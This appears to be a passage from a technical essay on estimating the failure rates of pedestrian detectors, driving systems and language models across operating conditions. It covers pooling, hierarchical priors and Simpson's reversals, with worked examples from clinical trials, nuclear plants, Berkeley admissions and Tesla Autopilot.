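Popov's calculation treats beliefs about different conditions as independent, so a clean mile in one condition does not change the estimated rate in another. He contrasts this with full pooling, which he considers an extreme form of dependence. In a pooled model, a clean mile on a sunny motorway also counts as a clean mile in every other condition.

That criticism is right when someone applies a pooled rate to a particular condition or to a new mix of conditions. But a pooled estimate of the overall rate from a random sample of real use is sound however the conditions are related.

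Popov acknowledges that full independence is also hard to justify. A single fault may cause failures in several conditions, and a change in how the car drives may alter its accident rate in all of them. A detector that has trouble with dark clothing will probably do badly on both clear and rainy nights, so an assessor who has seen it fail in one condition has some reason to worry about the other.

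Assuming that beliefs about the conditions' error rates are independent can also understate uncertainty, because an unexpectedly high rate in one condition then tends to be offset by an unexpectedly low rate in another, which makes the overall rate look more certain. Popov tested this with the starting beliefs and mix from the five-condition example. As he raised the correlation between the conditions from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the overall rate rose from 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which doubled its standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points. He leaves open how an assessor should choose the correlation, which nobody can measure directly because it describes beliefs about unknown rates.

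### Separate rates on real driving images

Herd and colleagues used CUBICS to assess a pedestrian detector, the recent model YOLOv12, which they trained on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images labelled by weather and time of day. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Condition | People | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
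| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |

Overall recall is close to recall on clear days, even though the detector misses most people in fog at dawn or dusk. Removing the 22 people in that condition from the data would raise overall recall by only 0.04 percentage points. A maker who looked only at overall recall would have almost no reason to fix the problem or exclude the condition.

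This is good evidence that an overall error rate can hide a condition in which a model does badly, but separate rates are easy to estimate for that detector because it fails often enough to leave a useful number of failures in most conditions. The detector in the running example has only 25 failures, and the absence of failures in fog is almost no evidence about its error rate there.

Herd and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight conditions and known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates over the course of 5,000 demands but remained less certain in rare conditions. The simulation followed the method's own assumptions and gave it the correct condition every time, so it shows that the calculation works when those assumptions hold.

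### Uncertain and wrong labels

In real use, the system's operating condition may be uncertain. CUBICS then divides each result among the cells according to their probabilities, as in the earlier 80/20 example. It estimates the probability of each feature, such as rain or darkness, and multiplies these to get the probability of each cell.

This *fractional updating* keeps the total right but makes the conditions look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather and 1% in fog, the two are equally common, and a weather sensor is right 80% of the time in both. As data accumulates, the estimates will approach about 0.39% for clear weather and 0.71% for fog, rather than the true rates.

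The method goes wrong because it ignores what a failure reveals about the weather. When the sensor reports clear weather, there is still a 20% chance of fog, and the detector is ten times as likely to miss someone in fog. After a miss, the probability of fog is therefore

(0.2 × 1%) / (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1%) = 71%

The method assigns only 20% of that failure to fog. An assessor could avoid the bias by estimating the failure rates and the uncertain labels together, but this would require a more complicated model.

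Plainly wrong condition labels do the most harm in conditions with little data. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved between 0% and 50% of the results from clear days into two harder conditions, snow at night and fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate for snow at night changed only moderately because that condition had plenty of data, but the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk was much more sensitive. By their counts, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the fog condition adds about 42 people, of whom the detector found about 28. This raises the apparent recall in fog from its true 23% to 51%.

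Wrong labels can make the error rate for a small cell look falsely precise, although Herd and colleagues conclude that they mainly make the separate rates less useful. Their measure of uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of results in the cell, so the 42 people wrongly labelled as fog lower it from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate for fog becomes both more optimistic and apparently more certain. Mistakes in the other direction do little damage, since 22 people from fog would be a small share of a cell with more than 4,000 people from clear days.

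The same thing could happen in the running example. If 1% of the 6,000 clear-day demands were mislabeled "fog" and all 60 passed, the fog cell would show 80 demands without a failure instead of 20. The upper bound on its failure rate would fall from 13.9% to 3.7% without any extra tests in fog. Before relying on a rate for a rare condition, an assessor should check its labels by hand, which takes little work when the cell is small.

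### Whether the pooled figure is overconfident

Herd and colleagues also compare the pooled recall with a total built from the separate conditions. Both are 65.3%, but the second has 21 times as much "uncertainty mass". They take this as a sign that the pooled figure may be overconfident.

The ratio mostly reflects the number of cells. The pooled figure has an uncertainty mass of about 2/N, where N is the total number of people. A cell with n people has an uncertainty mass of 2/(n + 2) and makes up n/N of the total, so it also contributes roughly 2/N. Adding up k cells gives about 2k/N, which is k times the pooled value. Splitting the same results into more cells would therefore increase the calculated uncertainty even if the detector performed identically in all of them. The ratios for different types of object fit this explanation, at 25 for cars, which are common enough to fill most cells,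 and 15 for bicycles, which are much rarer.

The ordinary standard error of the pooled recall is 0.30 percentage points, and by the variance identity it already includes the differences between conditions. The larger uncertainty mass would be appropriate for a test on only about 1,150 people, which would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Splitting the results by condition does not justify discarding the information from the other 23,500 people. People in the same image may not be independent, which would make the true standard error larger, but that would also affect a total built from separate conditions.

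The pooled rate's uncertainty of 0.30 points is far too small when someone uses the rate for a different question, such as how the model performs on people in fog or in a city where fog is common. Separate rates reflect the uncertainty in those cases more accurately, even if the range is very wide.

When a condition has very few examples, the estimate may depend almost entirely on the starting belief. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates recall in that condition at 33%, because it combines the single miss with a default starting belief of 50%, weighted as two observations. The detector found about 66% of trucks overall, but without pooling, the results for thousands of other trucks don't affect the estimate.

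## The case for partial pooling across conditions

Partial pooling would let the thousands of other trucks inform the estimate for trucks in fog at night, without assuming that the detector finds trucks equally well in every condition. The less data a cell has, the more its estimate draws on the other cells.

### Cell rates from a common distribution

A detector that misses between 0.1% and 0.5% of pedestrians in nine conditions will probably not miss 40% in the tenth. A *hierarchical model* expresses this expectation mathematically. Each cell has its own failure rate, and its failures follow the binomial distribution as before. The added assumption is that the cell rates come from a common distribution. The centre of that distribution is the typical rate, and its spread shows how much the cells differ. The assessor estimates both from the results.

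The usual choice for the common distribution is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Write m for a + b, so that the mean is a/m. A large m means that the cell rates lie close together. Averaging the binomial formula over all the rates a cell might have gives the chance of f failures in n demands:

P(f) = C(n, f) × B(a + f, b + n − f) / B(a, b)

This formula is the *beta-binomial distribution*, where B is the Beta function, the area under the curve pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. The distribution depends on a and b but not on the unknown cell rates, so an assessor can fit a and b to the counts from all the cells.

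Once a and b have values, each cell updates by counting, and its estimated rate is (a + f)/(m + n). The same expression is a weighted average of the cell's own rate and the group mean:

estimate = [n/(n + m)] × (f/n) + [m/(n + m)] × (a/m)

The number m is the strength of the prior, measured in demands. For a cell with m demands, the estimate weights the cell's own results and the group mean equally. With many more demands, the estimate depends almost entirely on the cell's own results, and with far fewer, it stays close to the group mean.

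Take Beta(1, 399) for the pedestrian detector, which has a mean of 0.25% and a strength of 400 demands.

| Cell | Demands | Failures | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 6 | 0.100% | 94% | 0.109% |
| Clear night | 2,500 | 10 | 0.400% | 86% | 0.379% |
| Rain by day | 1,200 | 6 | 0.500% | 75% | 0.438% |
| Rain or fog at night | 300 | 3 | 1.000% | 43% | 0.571% |

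The clear-day rate barely changes, while the rate for rain or fog at night falls by almost half. That cell's 95% interval also narrows, from 0.2%–2.9% to about 0.16%–1.25%. If the prior is right, the other 9,700 demands make the estimate much more precise.

The shrinkage also lowers the overall rate. Weighted by the 40/30/20/10 operating mix, the new cell rates give 0.30% instead of 0.36%, or about 580 fewer expected misses per million pedestrians. Most of the drop comes from rain or fog at night. The prior pulls every cell towards the raw test rate of 0.25%, which is low because 60% of the test took place on clear days. An assessor who centres the prior on this rate therefore makes the overall estimate depend on the test mix, even though it was meant to be independent of that mix.

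### The fog cell

Fog at night had 20 demands and no failures. With the same prior, its estimated rate is 1/420, or 0.238%. The estimate for rain at night, with 3 failures in 280 demands, is 0.588%. These estimates make fog at night appear less than half as dangerous as rain at night, and safer than a clear night.

The fog results have a weight of only 5%, so the estimate for fog is essentially the group mean, lowered slightly because no failures occurred in fog. Pooling reduces the 95% upper limit from 13.9% to 0.71%, but almost none of that reduction comes from tests in fog.

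It is a mistake to treat the cells as *exchangeable*, which means assuming that nothing known before the test marks any of them as riskier than another. Driving in fog at night is already known to be riskier. The Beta(1, 399) prior gives a foggy night the same expected error rate as a typical condition, and 20 demands are far too few to correct it.

One fix is to centre the prior on the error rate for night driving in bad weather. Beta(4, 396) has the same strength of 400 demands but a mean of 1.0%, and it gives a fog rate of 4/420, or 0.952%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.8%. Fog and rain at night now have similar estimates, which is much more sensible given only 20 fog demands, none of which failed.

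The new prior also needs evidence. Its strength of 400 is more than the 280 rainy-night demands in the test, so those demands alone can't justify it. The makers might support it with results from an earlier version of the detector. If an assessor instead built the prior from the 280 rainy-night demands and counted each as a full demand in fog, the result would be 3 failures in 300, the same as fully pooling rain and fog. The estimate of 0.952% also depends on the assumption that fog resembles rain. If the detector misses 5% of people in fog, the repaired estimate is still far too low.

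### Separate effects for weather and light

Instead of choosing a group for each cell by hand, an assessor can build the known differences into the model. This usually works on the *log-odds* scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where any number corresponds to a rate between 0 and 1. For weather w and light l, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + α(w) + β(l) + γ(w, l)

The first term, μ, is a baseline. The next two are the effects of weather and light, and the last is their *interaction*, which is how much a particular combination raises or lowers the risk beyond those two effects. Adding on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds, which nearly equal the rate when failures are rare.

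In the running example, night multiplies the miss rate by four in clear weather, from 0.1% to 0.4%. Rain multiplies it by five in daylight, from 0.1% to 0.5%. With no interaction, the rate in bad weather at night should be 0.1% × 4 × 5 = 2.0%, or six misses in 300 demands. There were three. A cell with six expected misses will have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the shortfall could easily be chance.

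A model with no interaction, fitted to all four cells, puts the miss rate for rain or fog at night at 1.3%. If the assessor allows an interaction but shrinks it towards zero, the estimate falls between 1.3% and the cell's own rate of 1.0%. The simple model, which treats the other three cells as examples of a typical condition, gave 0.571%. The model with the shrunken interaction instead uses those cells to estimate the separate effects of darkness and of rain or fog. This is plainly better here, since both raise the miss rate wherever the test can separate them.

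Exchangeability is also easier to defend in this model. The assessor needs only to have no reason to expect a larger leftover effect in one combination than in another, once the model has allowed for weather and light. They no longer have to believe that a foggy night is as likely to be safe as a clear day. The model still can't estimate the effect of fog from a test with almost no fog. If the test had plenty of foggy days, the model could estimate that effect from them and combine it with the effect of darkness to estimate the error rate on foggy nights.

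### How much the cells differ

The prior strength of 400 was an assumption. To estimate it, an assessor checks whether the cells differ by more than chance would produce. If every cell had a failure rate of 0.25%, the expected failures would be 15 on clear days, 6.25 on clear nights, 3 in daytime rain and 0.75 in rain or fog at night. The observed counts were 6, 10, 6 and 3. Chance alone would rarely produce counts this far from the expected ones, so the cells' rates almost certainly differ.

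Under the beta-binomial formula, the distribution that makes the four counts most likely is close to Beta(2.7, 690), with a mean of 0.39% and a strength, m, of about 690 demands. But four cells are too few to estimate the spread well, and a standard 95% likelihood range for m runs from about 60 demands to about 10,000. At the low end, the estimate for rain or fog at night is 1.0%, the same as with no pooling. At the high end it is 0.29%, close to full pooling, so the test results alone hardly narrow the choice between the three approaches for this cell.

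*Empirical Bayes* picks the best-fitting a and b and then treats them as known. With Beta(2.7, 690), the 95% interval for rain or fog at night is about 0.2% to 1.1%, which is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about m. *Full Bayes* puts a further prior on the centre and the spread and averages over their plausible values, which usually gives wider intervals. The two methods tend to agree when there are hundreds of cells, but with only four, the prior on the spread strongly affects the full Bayes result.

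*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses this choice for clinical trials that borrow data from a few earlier ones. It warns against a uniform prior on the spread with a high upper limit, a popular option that puts so much weight on enormous differences between trials that the analysis practically ignores the earlier data, even though the prior looks neutral. The paper uses a half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve, with a scale of 1 for the standard deviation of the log-odds. This puts 95% of the prior probability between 0.03 and 2.24. At 0.03 the groups are nearly identical, and at 2.24 a group one standard deviation above the centre has about nine times the typical odds.

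For a safety claim, the assessor should fix this prior before seeing the results and report the estimates under several alternative priors. Someone who chooses the spread after seeing the results could change the estimate for rain or fog at night by a factor of three without contradicting the data.

### From Stein's estimator to nuclear plants

The idea that separate groups should share evidence owes much to a result Charles Stein proved in 1956. He showed that when someone estimates three or more averages together, each with normally distributed error of the same known size, the separate sample averages are not the best set of estimates. In 1961, Stein and Willard James published an estimator that shrinks all the sample averages by an amount that depends on the data. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the sample averages whatever the true averages are, even if the quantities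 are unrelated.

That guarantee covers the total error over all groups, so the estimate for a particular group can be worse. Groups that really are unusual are most at risk, because shrinkage pulls their estimates towards the rest. This may not matter for batting averages, but a safety assessor examining a pedestrian detector is looking for unusually dangerous conditions, and underestimating the danger of one is worse than overestimating it by the same amount. Stein's result is therefore a good argument for partial pooling when the claim concerns typical accuracy across conditions, but a weaker one when it concerns the worst condition.

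Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with components such as emergency pumps and diesel generators. One plant may record few failures or none, but many plants have similar equipment. Risk assessors fit a distribution, called a population variability curve, to the failure rates across plants, then update it with each plant's own record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823 (2003), covers both empirical Bayes and hierarchical Bayes for such data. Later work has relaxed assumptions about the curve's shape. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* found that, in simulated and real component data, a method that assumes no fixed shape could achieve a lower total squared error than the other Bayesian methods.

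Pumps of the same type at different plants are closer to exchangeable than weather conditions are. Before looking at the records, an engineer may have no reason to expect the pumps at one plant to be worse than those at another. Most people would expect error rates to differ between fog and sunshine, so the nuclear precedent supports partial pooling of operating conditions only after the statistical model has allowed for the known differences.

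### Letting a cell opt out

An assessor may suspect that one cell is different without knowing which. A *robust mixture* allows for this by giving each cell a prior probability π of belonging to the group and borrowing information from it, and a probability 1 − π of being estimated separately with its own prior. The results then update these probabilities. Medical statisticians call this the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, and use it in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of disease at once. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes a version in which the log-odds of the borrowing groups share a normal distribution. The smaller the variance of that distribution, the more strongly each estimate moves towards the common mean.

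Neuenschwander and colleagues applied such mixtures to a trial of the cancer drug imatinib in 179 patients with ten types of sarcoma, with 2 to 29 patients per type. They measured the effect of borrowing by *effective sample size*, the number of patients of one type that would give an equally precise estimate without borrowing.

| Type of sarcoma | Patients who benefited | Effective sample size, full borrowing | π = 90% | π = 75% | π = 50% |
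|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liposarcoma | 7 of 29 | 76 | 68 | 59 | 43 |
| Ewing | 0 of 13 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 24 |
| MPNST (a nerve-sheath tumour) | 1 of 5 | 57 | 48 | 39 | 23 |
| Rhabdomyosarcoma | 0 of 2 | 54 | 43 | 33 | 18 |

With full borrowing, the estimate from two patients with rhabdomyosarcoma is as precise as one from 54 patients. This effective sample size falls to 18 when the mixture starts with a 50% chance that the tumour type stands alone. In both cases, nearly all of the precision comes from patients with other tumours. Neuenschwander and colleagues consider even the 18 a substantial gain in information. But effective sample size measures how concentrated an estimate is, not how close it is to the truth, so the gain is real only if the model is right.

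They also report that the data increased the weight on borrowing for every tumour type, and conclude that full borrowing was justified. This is weak evidence for rhabdomyosarcoma, which had only two patients, neither of whom responded. The stand-alone prior is centred on a response rate of 50%, whereas about 15% of all the patients benefited. Two patients without a response are roughly twice as likely under a 15% rate as under that prior. The weight therefore rises mostly because the stand-alone prior predicts badly, and two patients are too few to show that rhabdomyosarcoma resembles the other types.

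The same problem is worse in the fog cell. Suppose fog has a 50% chance of belonging to the group, with the prior Beta(1, 399), and a 50% chance of standing alone, with the flat prior Beta(1, 1). This mixture works well when failures appear. If the detector had missed two of the 20 people in fog, the weight on the group prior would fall to 4% and the estimated miss rate would be 13%. With the group prior alone, the estimate would be 0.71%, far below the observed 10%.

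With no misses in 20 demands, however, the weight on borrowing rises from 50% to 95%, and the fog estimate is 0.44%. The weight rises this much because the flat stand-alone prior has a mean miss rate of 50%, which makes a clean record unlikely under it. Yet the record is almost no evidence of whether fog is like the other conditions. A more realistic stand-alone prior, such as Beta(1, 99), gives a weight of 53%, which is about as much as 20 clean demands can justify, and an estimate of 0.52%. When failures are rare, a flat stand-alone prior therefore makes the mixture less cautious than it appears.

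The starting weight π is also hard to choose. People rarely have good prior information about it, so *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* repeats the advice to set it at 50% for every group. That default is reasonable for tumour types that nobody can rank, but an assessor has good reason to start lower for fog at night.

### A range of priors for language models

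Every version so far requires the assessor to choose a single prior. *Imprecise probability* lets the assessor state a set of priors and calculate the estimate under each. For fog, an assessor who can't decide whether a prior of strength 400 should be centred on 0.25% or 1.0% would report an estimated rate between 0.24% and 0.95%. The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on a judgement that the test did not resolve.

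*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a hierarchical model called HIP-LLM. HIP-LLM divides a language model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It shares evidence among subdomains in the same domain but not between domains, on the grounds that skill at coding is weak evidence of skill at law. An assessor who disagrees can place two domains under a larger one so that they share evidence.

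The model works with success rates. Write θ for the success rate in a subdomain, μ for the typical success rate in its domain and ν for the strength of the pooling, which is the quantity m above. Then

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), μ ~ Beta(a, b), ν ~ Gamma(c, d)

where the symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The Gamma distribution covers all positive numbers and here has a mean of c/d. Two sets of weights then turn the subdomain rates into a total. Each domain's success rate is the average of its subdomains, weighted by their shares of use, and the model's overall rate is the average of its domains, weighted in the same way. The shares can themselves be uncertain.

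The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d. The program computes the result for many combinations of these values and reports an envelope, the lowest and highest probability it finds for each possible claim. In the experiments, changing a and b mainly moved the estimate up or down, while changing c and d mainly changed the width of the envelope.

It is easy to make mistakes when turning a belief into these ranges. In one worked example, an assessor thinks that the success rate in reasoning is between 80% and 90%, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into a between 8 and 18, b between 2 and 4, c between 3 and 10, and d equal to 0.1. The values of c and d give the intended strength of 30 to 100, but the ranges for a and b allow a = 8 with b = 4, whose mean is 67%. The set of priors is therefore much broader than the stated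 belief.

Four language models released in 2024 and 2025 were tested on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 84% in RACE-H, a set of high-school comprehension questions. GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. If RACE-H's share of the reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, these scores imply that Sonnet's success rate falls from 89% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 87% to 59%. The example shows why the mix of operating conditions needs explicit weights, but GPT-4o's RACE-H score is doubtful. The same results also rank GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, which a score of 55% would rule out.

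HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure. A model with an 85% success rate has about a 20% chance of completing ten independent tasks. The tasks are independent only if each starts in a fresh session, because a model that remembers earlier tasks may carry a mistake forward.

The experiments give little information about partial pooling. Each domain has only two subdomains, so the spread between them has to be estimated from two results and depends heavily on the prior. The main experiments also let c and d range from 1 to 25, which puts the prior mean of the pooling strength between 0.04 and 25 tasks. The basic-Python benchmark has 257 tasks, so even at a strength of 25 its own results would get 91% of the weight in its estimate, and the subdomains barely influence one another.

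Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. They compared HIP-LLM with separate estimates for each subdomain and with HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model that uses a single prior. The table gives the results for the smaller test, with 1,900 tasks in four subdomains and the correct operating mix.

| Method | Median estimate | Error, in percentage points | 90% interval |
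|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates, flat priors | 57.8% | 0.8 | 54.9%–60.6% |
| Separate rates, priors centred on the true rates | 58.0% | 0.6 | 55.4%–60.4% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 1.1 | 54.6%–60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4%–58.2% | 0.4–1.2 | 54.5%–61.0% |

The hierarchical model with a single prior had a slightly larger error than separate rates with flat priors, but all the errors are small compared with the intervals, so the difference is no evidence against pooling. HIP-LLM's range of medians is narrow because the choice of prior matters little with this much data. In the test with ten times as many tasks, two of the three published HIP-LLM median ranges lie entirely below the method's 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those figures must contain a mistake.

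Even the smaller test has about 800 failures, compared with 25 for the pedestrian detector. With so many failures, separate rates already work well and pooling adds little. The simulation therefore doesn't show how HIP-LLM would perform on a cell like fog, where the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

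## When adding conditions together reverses a comparison

Many safety claims compare two systems, such as an old detector and its replacement, or a driverless car and human drivers. The two rarely operate in the same mix of conditions, so the one with the lower error rate in every condition can still have the higher overall rate.

### Better in both cells, worse in total

Suppose testers try two pedestrian detectors on 10,000 demands each, detector A mostly by day and detector B equally by day and night.

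| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 9 failures in 9,000 (0.10%) | 4 in 5,000 (0.08%) |
| Night | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 in 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Total | 19 in 10,000 (0.19%) | 44 in 10,000 (0.44%) |

B's failure rate is a fifth lower than A's both by day and at night, yet its overall rate is more than twice as high. This is a *Simpson's reversal*, a comparison that goes one way in every condition and the other way in the total. Statisticians named it after Edward Simpson, who wrote about such tables in 1951. According to Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the association in Simpson's examples only disappeared. Cohen and Nagel had already described a full reversal in 1934.

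With so few failures, the only statistically clear difference is the misleading one between the overall error rates, which is 0.25 percentage points, or 3.2 standard errors. The daytime rates differ by 0.02 points (0.4 standard errors) and the night rates by 0.2 points (0.6 standard errors). An assessor who trusts only clear differences would pick A. For an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 35,000 night demands per detector, or 350,000 daytime ones.

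B may not be better in either condition. Two more daytime failures would put its daytime rate above A's, and if the detectors were equally good, B would have the lower rate in both conditions about a quarter of the time by chance. But B's overall failure rate is not evidence against it. If both detectors failed on 0.093% of daytime demands and 0.83% of night demands, the pooled rates from the two tests, their expected overall rates would be 0.17% for A and 0.46% for B. The different mixes of day and night demands in the two tests would alone produce a wider gap than the one observed.

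### When a reversal can happen

Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the shares of A's and B's demands that fall in cell i, and pᵢ and qᵢ for their failure rates there. The difference between the overall rates splits into two parts:

R(A) − R(B) = Σ bᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ

The first sum is the difference in performance, averaged over B's mix of conditions. In the example, it is +0.11 percentage points, which favours B. The second sum is the effect of the different mixes, which is −0.36 points because A met far fewer pedestrians at night. Together they give the observed difference of −0.25 points.

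If B is better in every cell, the first sum is positive, so the comparison reverses only if the second sum is negative and larger in magnitude. The second sum is zero when the mixes match. It is also zero when A fails equally often in every cell, because the differences between the shares add up to zero. Swapping A and B in the formula shows that B's rates must differ between cells too. A reversal therefore requires that the mixes differ and that each detector fails more often in some conditions than in others.

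An overall error rate always lies between the best and worst cell rates, so B's total can exceed A's only if B's worst cell rate is above A's best. Here B's worst is 0.8%, well above A's best of 0.1%, so a reversal is possible. The same check works for success rates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, about 61% of men recover with treatment and 57% without it, while about 44% of women recover with treatment and 40% without it. The overall recovery rate is therefore between 44% and 61% with treatment and between 40% and 57% without it. These ranges overlap, so the treatment could look useless or harmful in the total.

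A small difference between the mixes can reverse the comparison. If night made up 10% of A's test, B's total would exceed A's once night made up just over 15% of B's test. Detectors that fail ten times as often in bad conditions as in good ones are especially prone to this reversal.

### Standardising to one mix

*Standardisation* removes the effect of differences in the day/night mix by weighting both detectors' cell rates with the same shares. With 90% day and 10% night, the rates are 0.19% for A and 0.15% for B. With equal shares, they are 0.55% and 0.44%. B's rate is a fifth lower under any mix because it is a fifth lower in both cells. If each detector had the lower rate in one cell, the overall comparison would depend on the weights, and the assessor should use the operating mix, as when reweighting one system's rates for winter.

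A standardised comparison uses the right mix of conditions, but its result is often much less certain. Across both tests, 70% of the demands were by day. With that weighting, A's rate is 0.37% and B's is 0.30%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 points in A's favour to 0.29 points in B's, so these tests don't show which detector is better.

Testers can avoid the problem by running both detectors on the same recordings, so that both face the same mix of conditions. This is easy for a detector that only labels images, but hard for a car, whose actions change what happens next.

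Partial pooling can make the estimates for each condition show the same misleading order as the totals. Suppose an assessor shrinks each detector's rate in each condition towards that detector's own overall rate, with a prior strength of 400 demands. A's night rate falls from 1.0% to 0.769%, while B's falls only from 0.8% to 0.773%, because B has five times as many night demands. The day estimates become 0.104% for A and 0.107% for B, so B now looks slightly worse in both conditions. If the assessor instead shrinks both night rates towards the combined night rate of 0.83%, they become 0.95% for A and 0.80% for B, which keeps the original order.

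### Choosing between the total and the cells

Simpson saw that the choice between separate tables and a combined one depends on what the numbers represent. In one of his examples, a treatment is associated with better survival among men and among women, but not when the two groups are combined. He trusted the separate tables, because a treatment that helps both sexes can hardly be worthless. In an example about playing cards, he trusted the combined table.

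In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that the same counts can require separate tables in one case and a combined table in another. When the counts describe a medical treatment, treated patients do worse than untreated ones among men and among women, but better when the sexes are combined. A doctor who believed every table would treat only patients whose sex was unknown, which Novick called ridiculous. The separate tables are the correct ones to use for this treatment. When the same counts describe plants, with colour in place of treatment and height in place of sex, the combined table is correct because a plant's colour affects how tall it grows. No statistical test can distinguish the two cases, since their counts are identical.

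We can reread the detector table in the same way, with "low speed" in place of "day" and "high speed" in place of "night". A and B are now complete driving systems that meet the same pedestrians on the same routes, and each sets its own speed. A slows down for 9,000 of its 10,000 pedestrians and B for only 5,000. B still fails less often at either speed, but its overall failure rate is 0.44%, compared with 0.19% for A. The total is the right figure for this comparison because slowing down is part of what makes A safe, and standardising for speed would erase that benefit.

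What Pearl calls the sure-thing theorem explains the difference. An action that makes an event more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups. Replacing detector A with B doesn't change how much driving happens at night, so a detector that is better in both cells is better overall. Replacing one driving system with another does change how much driving happens at high speed, so the theorem doesn't apply.

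Pearl's *back-door criterion* is a general rule for choosing a condition to split by. The choice of system must not affect the condition, and splitting by it must remove every misleading link between the system and failure. In the example, light meets both requirements if the trials differed only in detector and light. Light affects failures, neither detector affects the light, and A looks better only because testers used it mostly by day.

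Splitting by a condition can mislead even when the condition comes before the failure. Suppose two teams each test one detector, and dirty lenses are equally common in both tests, but the team with detector A flags even slight dirt. Comparing the detectors' overall error rates is fair. But A's flagged group includes slightly dirty lenses that the other team would leave unflagged, so A's lenses are cleaner on average among both flagged and unflagged recordings. Splitting by the flag therefore makes A look better than it is in both groups, even though neither detector affects the flag.

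Splitting the data by more conditions doesn't necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth, either. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every group of the same age and parental income. An assessor who keeps splitting the data can probably find a split in which the preferred system wins, so assessors should choose the conditions before seeing the results.

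Pearl reserves the word "paradox" for causal cases and calls the arithmetic alone a reversal. Dong, Cai and Zhao accept the distinction but find it somewhat ad hoc to define the paradox as causal. The dispute matters little to a safety assessor, who wants to know what will happen if one system replaces another, which is a causal question under either definition.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

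The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell found in 1975 that women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. Among applicants to the six largest departments, 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to the two that admitted the most people.

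Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, standardised the admission rates in these departments to one mix of applicants. The rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. Women had the higher rate in four departments and the lower rate in two, so this isn't a complete Simpson's reversal. Nearly all of the four-point difference comes from one department, which admitted 82% of its 108 women and 62% of its 825 men. Across the other five, the standardised rate is 33% for both sexes. A standardised average, like a total, can depend on one cell, so the individual cells are worth reading too.

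An applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, so Pearl's rule would rule out splitting by department when estimating the total effect of sex on admission. The split can still help answer the narrower question of whether departments treated their male and female applicants differently. It doesn't show whether something earlier steered women towards departments with few places. Similarly, splitting a driving system's failures by speed can show an engineer how well the system detects its surroundings at each speed, but not which car is safer.

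### Tesla's Autopilot and the type of road

Autopilot is a Tesla feature that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. From July 2018 to March 2021, Tesla's quarterly reports showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are less common. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of the difference road type explains.

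Tesla did not publish crashes or mileage by road type, so Goodall estimated them from two other studies. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. He counted these roads as freeways. In a national study of about 3,500 drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways, and Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas in both modes.

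That leaves one unknown in each quarter. In early 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway crash rate, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9. Goodall then gave both modes the national mix, 28% freeway and 72% other roads. This raised Autopilot's rate to 38.6 but the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage in that quarter fell from 51% to 22%.

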